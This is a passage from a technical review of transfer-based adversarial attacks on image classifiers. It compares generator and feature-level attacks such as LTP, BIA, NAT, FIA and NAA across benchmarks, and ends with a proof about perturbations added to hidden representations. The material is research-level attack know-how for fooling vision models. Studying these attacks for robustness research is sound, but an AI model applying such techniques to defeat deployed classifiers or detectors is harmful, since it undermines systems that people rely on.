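*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* also compared LTP with two output-label attacks, GAP and CDA, on object detectors, a comparison missing from NRDM's detector tests. Without an attack, the detectors' mean average precision was 62.7%. With a limit of 16, generators trained on ImageNet lowered it to 14.5% with GAP, 14.4% with CDA and 9.3% with LTP, averaged over the five surrogates. The hidden-layer loss therefore helped across tasks, but the output-label attacks achieved most of the same reduction without it. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTP did slightly worse than CDA, lowering precision to 10.2% compared with CDA's 9.7%.

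The content of the training images mattered surprisingly little. LTP's average fooling rate on ImageNet classifiers was 90.8% when it trained on 40,000 comic-book images and 89.4% when it trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. (Both averages include the surrogate.) Chest X-rays worked much less well, at 62.0%. The generator seems to learn largely from the surrogate's filters, as long as the training images are varied enough to activate them.

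Adversarial training was a better defence. A generator trained on SqueezeNet, with a limit of 16, raised the error rate of a PGD-trained network by only 3.3 percentage points, but it raised the error rate of a group of adversarially trained Inception networks by 33.7 points.

The paper shows pictures of filters in VGG-16 and SqueezeNet that respond to similar textures, as evidence that different networks share middle-layer features. Its supplement also reports centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images, with a maximum score of 1. The layers that LTP attacks in VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 score 0.75. But a later layer of VGG-16 is slightly more similar to the DenseNet-121 layer, at 0.79, and attacks on that later layer generally transferred less well. CKA also compares whole layers, so two layers can score highly even if no channel in one matches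 a channel in the other.

### BIA and the angle between activations

The Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) is for an attacker who doesn't know what task the victim performs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained generators only on ImageNet images and ImageNet classifiers, then attacked networks that classify other things, such as species of bird. (This is a different group from the one that developed NAA.)

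BIA minimises the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations:

$$L = \frac{\phi(x') \cdot \phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x') \rVert_2 \, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

The cosine doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4. Doubling both gives a squared distance of 25, but the cosine stays at its maximum of 1 because the proportions haven't changed. Swapping them, to 4 and 3, gives a squared distance of only 2 but lowers the cosine to 0.96. The first change scores better under LTP's objective and the second under BIA's. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the lowest possible cosine is 0. To reach it, the attack would have to turn off every neuron that was active and turn on at least one that was inactive.

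In VGG-16, BIA attacks the output of the third pooling stage, directly before the layer that LTP attacks. The main test on specialised tasks used nine victim models, which classified birds, cars and aircraft. With a perturbation limit of 10, BIA lowered their average accuracy from 90.9% to 51.1%, while CDA lowered it to about 70%.

A variant of BIA lowered accuracy further, to 40.7%. Some ImageNet channels respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar picture, so Zhang, Li and colleagues averaged all the channels at each position. The resulting map still outlined the object fairly well, and they gave more weight to the positions where the average was high.

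### One texture for almost every image

*NAT* reports that LTP and BIA add nearly the same circular texture to every photograph, although a generator can in principle give each photograph its own perturbation. To find out why, Nakka and Alahi measured how much LTP changed the activations of each of the 512 channels in layer 18 of VGG-16. LTP changed one channel much more than the rest, changed a handful moderately, and left about 424 (83%) largely unaffected.

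For each of the eight most disturbed channels, they then started from an arbitrary image and changed it until the channel responded as strongly as possible. The resulting pictures all contained circular patterns like those in the adversarial examples. The LTP paper, which Nakka co-wrote, had already reported in 2021 that the attack affects a few filters and suppresses the others or leaves them alone.

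As with NRDM, the squared distance encourages this by favouring a large change in one channel over small changes in many. Repeating a texture across the whole picture also helps, because it can disturb every entry in a channel at once, whatever the photograph shows. For the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, each channel in this layer has 784 entries, one for each position in a 28 by 28 grid.

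Nakka and Alahi infer that LTP and BIA transfer to a victim model only to the extent that it relies on this one kind of pattern. Other textures might work better on some victims, but a generator trained with a loss over the whole layer never produces them.

### How NAT trains its generators

NAT gives each generator the squared distance in a single channel:

$$L_j = \lVert \phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x) \rVert_2^2$$

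Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the whole feature map of channel $j$, which has 784 entries. If a channel responds to stripes, adding circles doesn't help its generator unless the circles also disturb that channel.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take VGG-16 as the surrogate and attack layer 18, which had worked best for LTP.
2. Train 512 generators briefly, one for each channel, on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. Each takes 15 minutes.
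3. Test all 512 on a held-out model, DenseNet-121, and keep the 40 that fool it most often.
4. Train these 40 generators on the full ImageNet training set.
5. Attack the victim with the highest-ranked generator first, then the second, and so on. With a budget of $k$ queries, the attack counts as successful if any of the $k$ images changes the victim's label.

Brief training makes the search practical. At 15 minutes each, 512 generators take 128 hours. If training time grows in proportion to the number of images, a full run takes about eight hours per generator, or nearly six months for all 512 on a single processor. Training on only 3% of the images probably has little effect on the ranking, because fooling rates in the LTP experiments levelled off after about 5,000 training images, and 3% of ImageNet is nearly 40,000.

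Unlike FIA and NAA, NAT ignores whether a channel counts for or against the correct class and just changes the channel's activations as much as possible. The test on DenseNet-121 indirectly filters out some unimportant channels, because a generator that disturbs one will seldom change the held-out model's label and so won't reach the final 40.

### Results on 41 networks

Nakka and Alahi tested NAT against 41 victims, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 10. Earlier papers on generators had used about five victims. The table gives average fooling rates for generators that all used VGG-16 as the surrogate.

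| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 7 transformers | 18 hybrid or efficient networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 16.0% | 27.2% |
| CDA | 60.9% | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 18.9% | 32.7% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 15.5% | 35.4% |
| NAT, 1 query | 84.0% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| NAT, 10 queries | 93.9% | 44.9% | 74.1% |
| NAT, 40 queries | 96.2% | 53.5% | 79.1% |

With one query, NAT's average over all 41 victims was 60.6%. LTP's was 46.1%, so NAT gained about 14 percentage points. (The paper's supplement gives LTP's average as 44.6%, which doesn't match the results for individual victims.)

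NAT's first generator beat all four baselines on 38 of the 41 victims. The exceptions were AlexNet and two plain vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. On the transformers, attacking one channel of a convolutional surrogate had no advantage over attacking the whole layer. NAT changed 18.0% of labels on ViT-B/16 and 18.1% on ViT-L/16, while BIA changed 19.2% and 18.8%.

The last column includes the convolutional networks ConvNeXt and ConvMixer and the transformer CrossViT, so its result doesn't represent networks halfway between the other two types. NAT's one-query fooling rate was 70.9% on ConvNeXt and 76.1% on ConvMixer but only 19.2% on CrossViT.

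The experiment uses DenseNet-121 both to choose the channels and as one of the victims. This overlap could inflate the results, but NAT's average lead over LTP on convolutional networks is 12.6 points with DenseNet-121 included and 13.0 points without it.

The researchers also tried choosing the channels with VGG-16 itself, so that the attacker needs no second network. With 40 queries, NAT still fooled the convolutional networks 95.6% of the time and the transformers 51.4%. The order of the generators matters more when the attacker has only one query. VGG-16 ranks channel 329 first, and *NAT*'s supplement reports that this generator fools the 41 victims 56.4% of the time on average, about four points below the one that DenseNet-121 ranks first. After brief training, nearly all 512 generators fool VGG-16 often, so success against it is a poor predictor of which will transfer.

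### One channel against another

LTP is criticized for disturbing too few channels, yet each NAT generator targets only one. NAT can cover more of the layer by using many generators in turn, but this can't explain why it does better with a single query. That advantage must come from which channel it attacks.

The results for channel 241 support this. Its generator makes a pattern similar to those of LTP and BIA, and its fooling rates are close to LTP's on several victims. The table compares channel 241 with channel 250, which ranked first on DenseNet-121, and channel 391, which had the highest average.

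| Victim | LTP | Channel 241 | Channel 250 | Channel 391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 68.5% | 66.7% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.6% | 85.7% | 91.0% | 94.7% |
| GhostNetV2 | 73.4% | 58.9% | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 46.1% | 47.5% | 70.9% | 83.6% |
| EfficientNet | 37.3% | 37.0% | 60.6% | 63.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.7% | 11.5% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| All 41 victims | 46.1% | 43.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |

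Attacking a single channel is not an advantage in itself. The generator trained to attack channel 241 ranked 37th among the 40 fully trained generators and did slightly worse on average than LTP, which appears to behave much like an attack on this channel. LTP's loss favors the channels whose activations change most in VGG-16, and these are not necessarily the ones that matter most to other networks.

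NAT also has an advantage because its first generator is the best of 512 on DenseNet-121, whereas LTP has only one generator per layer. Nakka and Alahi point out that LTP and BIA also need a held-out model to choose the layer, but the LTP experiments compared only about five layers per surrogate, which gave far fewer chances to find an unusually good attack. A closer comparison would train many layer-wide generators, perhaps each on a random half of the channels, and choose the one that works best on DenseNet-121.

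The ranking on DenseNet-121 helped predict how well the generators would fool other victims. The 20 highest-ranked generators averaged a fooling rate of 54.0% over the 41 networks, and the next 20 averaged 48.5%. Channel 391 ranked only sixth after the brief training, but after full training it had the highest fooling rate of all 40 on DenseNet-121. An attacker could have found it by testing the 40 generators on DenseNet-121 again after full training, and gained almost four points without testing on any other victim.

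Two of the paper's claims about individual generators are somewhat too strong. The text says channel 391's generator was the best on 23 of the 41 victims, but in the full results table it is the best on 20. The paper also says 37 of the 40 generators outperform the baselines, but by average fooling rate, 35 exceed the 44.6% that the supplement gives for LTP, and 33 exceed 46.1%.

### What ten queries add

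With more queries, the attacker can try several textures on the same photograph. This greatly increases the fooling rate, especially on transformers, where it rises from 25.0% to 44.9% with ten queries. The rate levels off after about 20 queries.

Some increase in the fooling rate is inevitable, because the attack needs only one success in $k$ tries. The generators complement one another to the extent that they fool the victim on different images. On ViT-B/16, the first ten generators have individual fooling rates between 11.5% and 18.3%. Ten queries would reach only 18.3% if the generators all succeeded on the same images, and about 81% if their successes were independent. The actual figure is 33.2%, so the generators do complement one another, but their successes overlap a great deal. Presumably some photographs are close to the victim's decision boundary, so almost any generator can push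 them across it.

The paper gives each baseline only one pattern. An attacker could also train ten LTP generators on different layers or surrogates and send all ten images, or combine GAP, CDA, BIA and LTP for four attempts. The ten-query figures show that NAT's generators differ usefully from one another, but without results for these alternatives, it is unclear whether training one generator per channel is the best way to get that variety.

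A control with random noise would also help, because ten samples of noise would change some labels. This matters little for ResNet-152, where one query changes 89.1% of labels, but it could matter for the plain vision transformers.

Sending ten images instead of one gives the victim's owner ten chances to notice the attack, and the attacker has to see the victim's labels to know which image worked. The one-query results apply to an attacker who can send only one image and gets no reply.

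### Birds, aircraft and cars

Nakka and Alahi also tested NAT on the nine specialised classifiers from the BIA experiments. They again trained the generators with ImageNet and VGG-16. The table shows the victims' accuracy, averaged over three networks for each task, so lower values mean a stronger attack. When the attacker makes several queries, a prediction counts as correct only if the victim is right every time.

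| Attack | Birds | Aircraft | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 90.8% |
| BIA | 47.9% | 45.3% | 59.6% | 50.9% |
| LTP | 45.9% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 50.1% |
| NAT, 1 query | 41.3% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 40.9% |
| NAT, 10 queries | 20.0% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 18.0% |
| NAT, 40 queries | 14.3% | 7.5% | 15.4% | 12.4% |

FACL, a newer generator attack that also uses the frequencies in an image, reduced average accuracy to 44.1%. With one query, NAT therefore beats the best baseline by about three percentage points, a much smaller gain than on ImageNet networks.

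Although NAT's first generator was stronger than LTP on average, LTP was stronger against two of the three victims based on ResNet-50 (one per task). For birds, LTP reduced the ResNet-50 victim's accuracy to 23.6%, while NAT reduced it to 36.5%. NAT did better against the other two bird classifiers, by about 12 to 15 points. All nine victims are based on relatives of ResNet, which the paper acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

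The comparison also leaves out the variants of BIA. The one that averages all the channels to find the object left 40.7% accuracy when trained on VGG-16, almost the same as NAT's 40.9% with one query. It uses all the channels because individual ones can be misleading on unfamiliar pictures, whereas NAT attacks only one. Their similar results suggest that attacking a single channel is one way to fix the whole-layer loss but isn't essential for transfer.

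### Results from a single surrogate

Nakka and Alahi used only one surrogate and one layer, because training hundreds of generators for each layer would have taken too much computation. They chose layer 18 because it worked best for LTP, but a different layer might be best for attacking single channels. They fully trained generators for only 40 of the layer's 512 channels, and some of these generators learned similar textures, which reduced the variety of the attacks.

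VGG-16 leaves more room for improvement than other surrogates. With VGG-16, LTP fooled ResNet-152 on 68% of images, and NAT's first generator raised this to 89.1%. But LTP reached about 99% with DenseNet-121. On SqueezeNet, LTP with DenseNet-121 reached 95.6%, versus 89.5% for NAT with VGG-16. The same happened on birds, cars and aircraft, where plain BIA left only 29.2% accuracy with the best of its four surrogates. An attacker who can choose the surrogate might therefore gain more from a better network than from picking out channels in VGG-16. NAT might also improve on LTP with the better surrogates, particularly against transformers, but the experiments don't test this.

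All 41 ImageNet victims had ordinary training, so the results also don't show whether NAT works against adversarially trained networks. LTP hardly affected some networks of that kind.

The researchers describe each channel as representing a distinct concept, and they interpret the high success rate after ten queries as a sign that different networks have similar neurons. As evidence that the generators disrupt these concepts, they show that each generator's texture resembles the picture that most strongly activates its channel. This resemblance is expected, because they optimised both pictures to affect the same channel of VGG-16, the surrogate. It confirms that each generator affects its channel in the surrogate, but the paper doesn't report the activations of any victim network.

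Single channels may not be the right units to attack, since Szegedy and colleagues found equally meaningful themes in random mixtures of neurons. An experiment could train 512 generators on random mixtures of the channels in layer 18, again keeping the best 40 on DenseNet-121. If these transferred as well as the single-channel generators and complemented one another as much, NAT's success would come from trying many directions and keeping the best, not from anything special about individual neurons.

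## The attacks compared on one benchmark

The papers on FIA, NAA and NAT each used their own surrogates, victims and settings, so their results can't be compared directly. In their February 2026 review, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran most attacks with the same surrogate (ResNet-50), perturbation limit (16) and number of steps (ten).

The victims were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained network. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies noisy copies of the image. The other three, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, are designed to remove the perturbation before a network classifies the image.

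### Feature-level attacks built on ResNet-50

The review's averages include ResNet-50 itself, where no transfer takes place. The averages below leave it out. (Some of the review's printed averages also don't match their own rows. For example, it gives FIA 38.6%, but FIA's 13 results average 41.0%.)

| Attack | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
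| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| ILA | 55.6% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| FMAA | 71.1% | 38.6% | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| DANAA | 79.6% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 51.6% |
| RPA | 82.7% | 52.2% | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| ILPD | 81.8% | 60.6% | 45.5% | 59.6% |
| P2FA | 93.2% | 69.5% | 48.8% | 66.8% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% |
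| LTP (generator) | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 73.0% |

FIA and NAA improve on MI-FGSM by three to four percentage points, while BFA more than doubles MI-FGSM's success rate. FIA's gain comes almost entirely from the convolutional networks, and NAA's comes mostly from the transformers. FIA would rank above NAA if ResNet-50 were included, because FIA fools ResNet-50 98.0% of the time, while NAA fools it 84.7% of the time.

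In the defence column, every attack scores between 40% and 45% on the adversarially trained network. These similar scores understate the differences between the attacks. The review counts every misclassified image as a success, including any that the network would have misclassified without an attack, so the perturbation probably did not cause most of these errors.

LTP's lead is hard to interpret. The review doesn't identify the surrogate used for the generators, and LTP fooled VGG-16 (99.8%) slightly more often than ResNet-50 (99.6%). LTP's generator also has the advantage of training on many images beforehand.

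### How the stronger attacks differ

RPA, FMAA and DANAA all build on the weighted sum of activations in FIA and NAA, but compute the weights differently.

The Random Patch Attack (RPA) masks square patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. A filter can often still detect a pattern when a few of its pixels are missing. If a mask removes each pixel with probability 0.3, it removes all nine pixels under a three-by-three filter only about once in 50,000 times. A mask that removes three-by-three patches with the same probability does so 30% of the time if the patches line up with the filter. RPA's masked copies of the image can therefore show how the class score changes when a local pattern is completely absent.

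FIA computes the weights once from the clean image, so they can become out of date as the image changes. The Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) recomputes them at each step and blends them with the earlier ones, much as MI-FGSM blends gradients.

NAA uses a straight path from a black image. DANAA replaces it with a curved path and scores 15 points higher on this benchmark. If the review ran both attacks on the same layer, this suggests the straight path was a poor choice for transfer.

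Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD) mixes the clean image's activations into those of the altered image. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the clean image and 10 on the altered one. With an equal mix, the later layers receive 7, a change of 3 instead of 6, so the attack has to disturb the layer more to have the same effect on the output.

The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) tries to separate features specific to the surrogate from features that a victim might also use. It first runs an ordinary iterative attack and computes feature weights from the partly altered images. The ordinary attack should weaken the features on which the surrogate relies most, so weights computed from later images should favor the remaining features. BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative neurons differently. Wang and colleagues attribute BFA's success to separating surrogate-specific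 features from shared ones, but they report success rates, which don't show which features the victims used.

The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) first changes the activations inside the network several times, guided by their importance, and then looks for pixels that reproduce the changed activations.

### Adding fine detail to the weights

SAFER is another successor to FIA, though the review didn't test it. Luo, Ge and Wang (2025) argue in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* that the masks and dimmed copies in earlier attacks mainly alter a picture's content. Convolutional networks also rely on high frequencies, which carry fine detail such as edges and texture.

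SAFER alters both before it computes the weights:

1. Divide the image into a five-by-five grid and replace each block, with probability 0.1, by a block from an image of another class.
2. Convert the result into frequencies, which describe the picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns.
3. Rotate this frequency map by a random angle of up to 45 degrees, add it to the original map at 40% strength, and convert the sum back into an image.
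4. Average the gradients over 30 such copies and use them as weights in FIA's loss.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, SAFER averaged 66.2% over seven other networks, three of them adversarially trained. NAA averaged 62.8%, RPA 62.2%, FIA 59.7% and MI-FGSM 27.7%.

Both changes to the image contribute to the attack's success. Over the same seven networks, replacing blocks alone gave an average success rate of 48.6%, mixing frequencies alone gave 60.8%, and using both gave 66.1%. Mixing frequencies alone was about as good overall as FIA's simple pixel masks, doing slightly worse on the four ordinary networks and better on the three adversarially trained ones.

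The evidence for high frequencies in particular is weaker. Luo and colleagues added noise to a growing region of the frequency map, starting with the finest patterns, and transfer improved as the region grew. But the largest region covered well over half the map. Wider regions also make the copies more varied, which could improve the weights at any frequency. Adding the same amount of noise to low and high frequencies separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

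### Why FIA and NAA gained so little

FIA beat MI-FGSM by 32 percentage points in the SAFER experiments but by only 3 in the review. This difference is surprising because Luo, Ge and Wang also worked on the review, and both sets of experiments used 1,000 images from the same kind of dataset, with the same limit, number of steps and step size.

The choice of victims explains little of it. This table compares the same attacks on the same kinds of victim:

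| Victim | Surrogate | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 (review) | 37.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-152 (SAFER) | 52.6% | 80.6% | 83.9% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 (review) | 57.9% | 71.2% | 61.6% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 (SAFER) | 50.3% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| PiT | ResNet-50 (review) | 22.5% | 19.9% | 29.6% |
| PiT | Inception v3 (SAFER) | 17.0% | 37.4% | 44.2% |

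In the SAFER experiments, FIA and NAA do much better than MI-FGSM against all three victims, including the transformer PiT. The transformers in the review are therefore not the main reason for the small gains reported there.

Defences account for part of the difference in the averages. In the SAFER experiments too, FIA and NAA gained less than five points over MI-FGSM against randomised smoothing and against NRP. The set-up of a defence can matter more than the choice of attack. MI-FGSM succeeded against NRP 2.5% of the time in the SAFER experiments but 58.5% in the review.

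Older results make it unlikely that feature-level attacks do poorly in the review simply because ResNet-50 is a poor surrogate for them. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, ILA added about 20 points to MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, at half the review's perturbation limit. In the review, ILA beats MI-FGSM by barely one point, and the method from that 2020 paper averages about 28%, less than MI-FGSM. The two papers used different victims, but ILA gains only six points even on the review's three convolutional networks.

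NAA may have a more specific problem with ResNet-50. Luo and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate when they combined feature-level attacks with three methods that change how gradients pass through the surrogate. They were surprised that NAA lost its earlier advantage. Since they changed both the surrogate and the gradients, the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

The choice of layer is a plausible cause. The main tests of FIA and NAA used other surrogates, so the review needed to find a suitable layer in ResNet-50. In Luo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, SAFER became much weaker when the attacked layer was too deep. The review gives only one result per attack, and its text doesn't report a comparison of layers. NAA's success rate of 84.7% on ResNet-50 also suggests that the settings may not suit the surrogate, since NAA reached at least 97% on Inception v3, ResNet-152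 and VGG-16 in the SAFER experiments.

The results for RPA also point to the settings, or at least the masks, as the cause. RPA beats FIA by 21 points in the review, so a hidden-layer loss can work well on ResNet-50. The two attacks differ mainly in the shape of their masks, and in the SAFER experiments with Inception v3 the gap between them was between two and three points. Either single-pixel masks are unusually bad for ResNet-50, or the review ran the two attacks with other differences, such as different layers.

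The surrogate's weights could also affect the results. The review recommends newer ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and make the networks more robust, but it doesn't compare the attacks under old and new weights. The review also shrinks the images to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the SAFER experiments kept them at 299 by 299.

The existing comparisons largely rule out the victim models, the perturbation limit and the number of steps as explanations for the different results. Nobody has tested the remaining explanations by changing one factor at a time. Running FIA and NAA in the review's code with Inception v3 as the surrogate would show whether that code reproduces the original gains. Running them on several layers of ResNet-50, with both sets of weights, would then show how much the results depend on those settings. Until then, the review is better evidence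 that FIA and NAA are sensitive to the set-up than that their original gains were wrong.

### Attacks that keep the output label

The review also tested attacks that keep the output loss but change the input, the gradients or the surrogate. The table again leaves out ResNet-50.

| Attack | Main change | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskBlock | Masks blocks of the image | 55.3% | 28.3% | 32.8% | 36.9% |
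| SIM | Averages over scaled pixel values | 62.2% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% |
| MIG | Uses integrated gradients | 61.6% | 38.5% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| DIM | Resizes and pads the image | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% | 45.6% |
| MEF | Looks for regions of stable high loss | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 75.7% |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the surrogate | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| OPS | Combines transformations and random perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 90.4% |

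The FIA and NAA papers did not compare their techniques with and without a hidden-layer loss. MaskBlock, SIM and MIG come close to providing that comparison. MaskBlock collects gradients from masked images, as FIA does, but uses them to attack the output label, and it does about as well as FIA. SIM averages gradients over copies of the image with scaled pixel values, and MIG uses integrated gradients, the kind of attribution from which NAA developed. Both beat NAA by almost seven points. In the review, these techniques work at least as well without a hidden-layer loss.

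The matches are only approximate, because MaskBlock hides blocks rather than scattered pixels and the attacks use different numbers of copies. The doubts about FIA's and NAA's settings also apply here. RPA, a feature-level attack that uses patch masks, beats all three of these output-label attacks with 57.3%.

The strongest output-label attacks beat every feature-level attack in the first table, including LTP. MEF searches for a perturbation whose loss stays high when the image changes slightly, so that success on the surrogate doesn't depend on one exact image. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients push images away from where real images of their class lie. OPS computes gradients under many transformations and small random changes. It fooled DiffPure 88.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for BFA.

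An attack therefore doesn't need to choose hidden neurons to transfer well. An output-label attack also has to change the surrogate's hidden activations, so it may disturb features that other networks share, even though it doesn't select those features.

Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different groups, because an attacker can combine them, for example by using BFA's weights with OPS's transformations or DRA's surrogate. The amount of computation also matters, because an attack that computes dozens of gradients per step uses more information than one that computes a single gradient. The review recommends that researchers report this computation, but its results tables don't include it.

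### Feature-level attacks with a chosen target

BFA's advantage disappears in targeted attacks, which the review ran for up to 300 steps. On the seven ordinary victims, BFA reached the chosen label 3.7% of the time on average, and ILPD 0.8%. Even on ResNet-50, BFA succeeded only 24.8% of the time. This isn't surprising, because both attacks are designed to disturb the original features, not to create those of another class.

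Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) did much better, at 47.6%. During the attack, it randomly mixes the activations of other, unaltered images into those of the adversarial example. The perturbation has to produce the chosen class despite this interference, which makes it less dependent on one exact pattern of activations.

The review's results don't show that changing hidden features consistently beats changing the final class scores for targeted attacks, although the review concludes that it does. Feature space FineTuning (FFT), which strengthens the chosen class's features in a middle layer and suppresses those of the original class, averaged 9.2% on the seven ordinary victims. The Logit Attack, which raises the chosen class's final score, averaged 14.6%. L2T, an input-transformation attack, averaged 77.6%, well ahead of CFM.

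### Other common evaluations

Several groups have tried to compare transfer attacks more fairly. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested 23 attacks, including TAP, ILA, FIA and NAA, against 11 defences. They judged only about half of earlier comparisons to be fair. Input-transformation attacks developed after DIM often average over several copies of an image, but papers compared them with a version of DIM that used only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave every attack the same number of copies, DIM beat all the later input-transformation attacks in their test.

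They also found that some attacks transferred less well when run for more steps, so a comparison at ten steps can favour an attack that peaks at that point. They recommend plotting success against the number of steps. Under the same perturbation limit, almost all the transfer attacks produced more noticeable changes than PGD, the standard iterative attack.

TA-Bench, from *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), avoids a weakness of the 2026 review by using ten networks as surrogates. Its 5,000 test images were ones that every victim classified correctly, so errors on clean images couldn't inflate the results. The attacks ran for 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 8. For the group of attacks that includes feature-level ones, transformers were generally better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks.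 A ranking based on ResNet-50 alone may therefore not hold for an attacker who uses another surrogate.

Li and colleagues point out that the FIA and NAA papers only resized images for their victim models, whereas deployed systems often crop them too. In a test with I-FGSM, preparing images as each victim normally does raised average accuracy under attack from 86.16% to 87.79%. This change is too small to explain why FIA's gains vary so much between papers. Li and colleagues' objection to weak baselines is more important. Many papers add a new loss to a basic attack without showing that it still helps once the attacker also uses good input transformations.

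The advantage of feature-level attacks may also depend on the victim's task. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images. FIA clearly beat MI-FGSM on only one of five victims, where it lowered accuracy to 40.4%, compared with 51.7% for MI-FGSM. On the other four, the accuracies under the two attacks differed by at most about one percentage point. Two of the victims had accuracies below 60% even without an attack, which left little room for a difference.

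These common evaluations don't include NAT. The 2023 benchmarks came out before NAT, and the 2026 review tested seven other untargeted generator attacks, including LTP. The NAT experiments also tested LTP, but the settings were too different to use its results to compare NAT with the attacks in the review. LTP changed ViT's label for 11.7% of images in the NAT experiments, which used VGG-16 and a limit of 10. In the review, which used a limit of 16, it succeeded 53.5% of the time on ViT. How NAT compares with BFA, P2FA or the best output-label attacks therefore remains unknown.

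## Perturbations added inside the network instead of to the image

Every attack in those benchmarks gives the victim model an altered image. An experimenter with access to a network's internals can instead create a representation-space perturbation by adding numbers directly to the activations of a hidden layer.

Gupta and colleagues argued in October 2025 that perturbations to an image can transfer between networks, but perturbations to hidden representations generally don't unless the networks' hidden layers are geometrically aligned. Two layers are aligned if moving their activations in the same direction, neuron by neuron, has the same meaning in both. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work for the ICLR 2026 conference, calls alignment "the deciding mechanism". This claim seems to conflict with the success of feature-level attacks, which also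 disturb hidden activations.

### One function, two hidden layers

The argument starts with a proof about a very simple network. Its hidden layer has $H$ neurons with activations $\phi(x)$, and its output is a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Let $f(x)$ be a score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the score of a wrong class. Now take any invertible matrix $Q$ and build a second network with activations $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $\tilde w = Q^\top w$. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every image:

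$$\tilde f(x) = \tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1} \phi(x) = f(x)$$

An altered image $x'$ therefore changes both networks' scores by the same amount. But if the attacker adds the same vector $\delta$ to each network's hidden layer, the surrogate's score rises by $w \cdot \delta$ and the victim's by $\tilde w \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta$, and these two amounts can be quite different.

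Suppose the surrogate has two neurons with output weights of 3 and 4. Whenever its activations are $(a, b)$, the victim's are $(b, -a)$, a 90-degree rotation. The victim's output weights are 4 and −3.

| | Surrogate's activations | Surrogate's score | Victim's activations | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (2, 1) | 10 | (1, −2) | 10 |
| Altered image | (3, 1) | 13 | (1, −3) | 13 |
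| Clean image, adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations | (2.6, 1.8) | 15 | (1.6, −1.2) | 10 |

The most harmful perturbation of length 1 for the surrogate is (0.6, 0.8), but adding it to the victim has no effect. If the attacker knew the rotation, they could apply it to the perturbation too and get (0.8, −0.6). Adding that to the victim raises its score by 5, as much as the original perturbation raises the surrogate's.

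### How much harm survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then let $Q$ be a random rotation (strictly, a random orthonormal matrix, which may also include a reflection). They limit the length of $\delta$ to $\epsilon$, here a limit on the activations rather than the pixels. The most harmful choice for the surrogate points along its output weights, $\delta = \epsilon w / \lVert w \rVert$, and raises its score by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$. Dividing the victim's rise by the surrogate's gives

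$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two networks' output weights, $w$ and $\tilde w$. In the example, the angle is 90 degrees and the ratio is 0.

A random rotation is equally likely to point $w$ in any direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/H$, and a typical coordinate is small when $H$ is large. $R$ is also as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the perturbation pushes the victim's score the wrong way for the attacker.

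The layer just before the class scores in ResNet-18 has 512 neurons. For that many dimensions, the expected size of the ratio, ignoring its sign, is

$$E|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{512\pi}} \approx 0.035$$

The proof also limits how often a larger share of the harm survives:

$$\Pr(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{H-1}{2}\,t^2\right)$$

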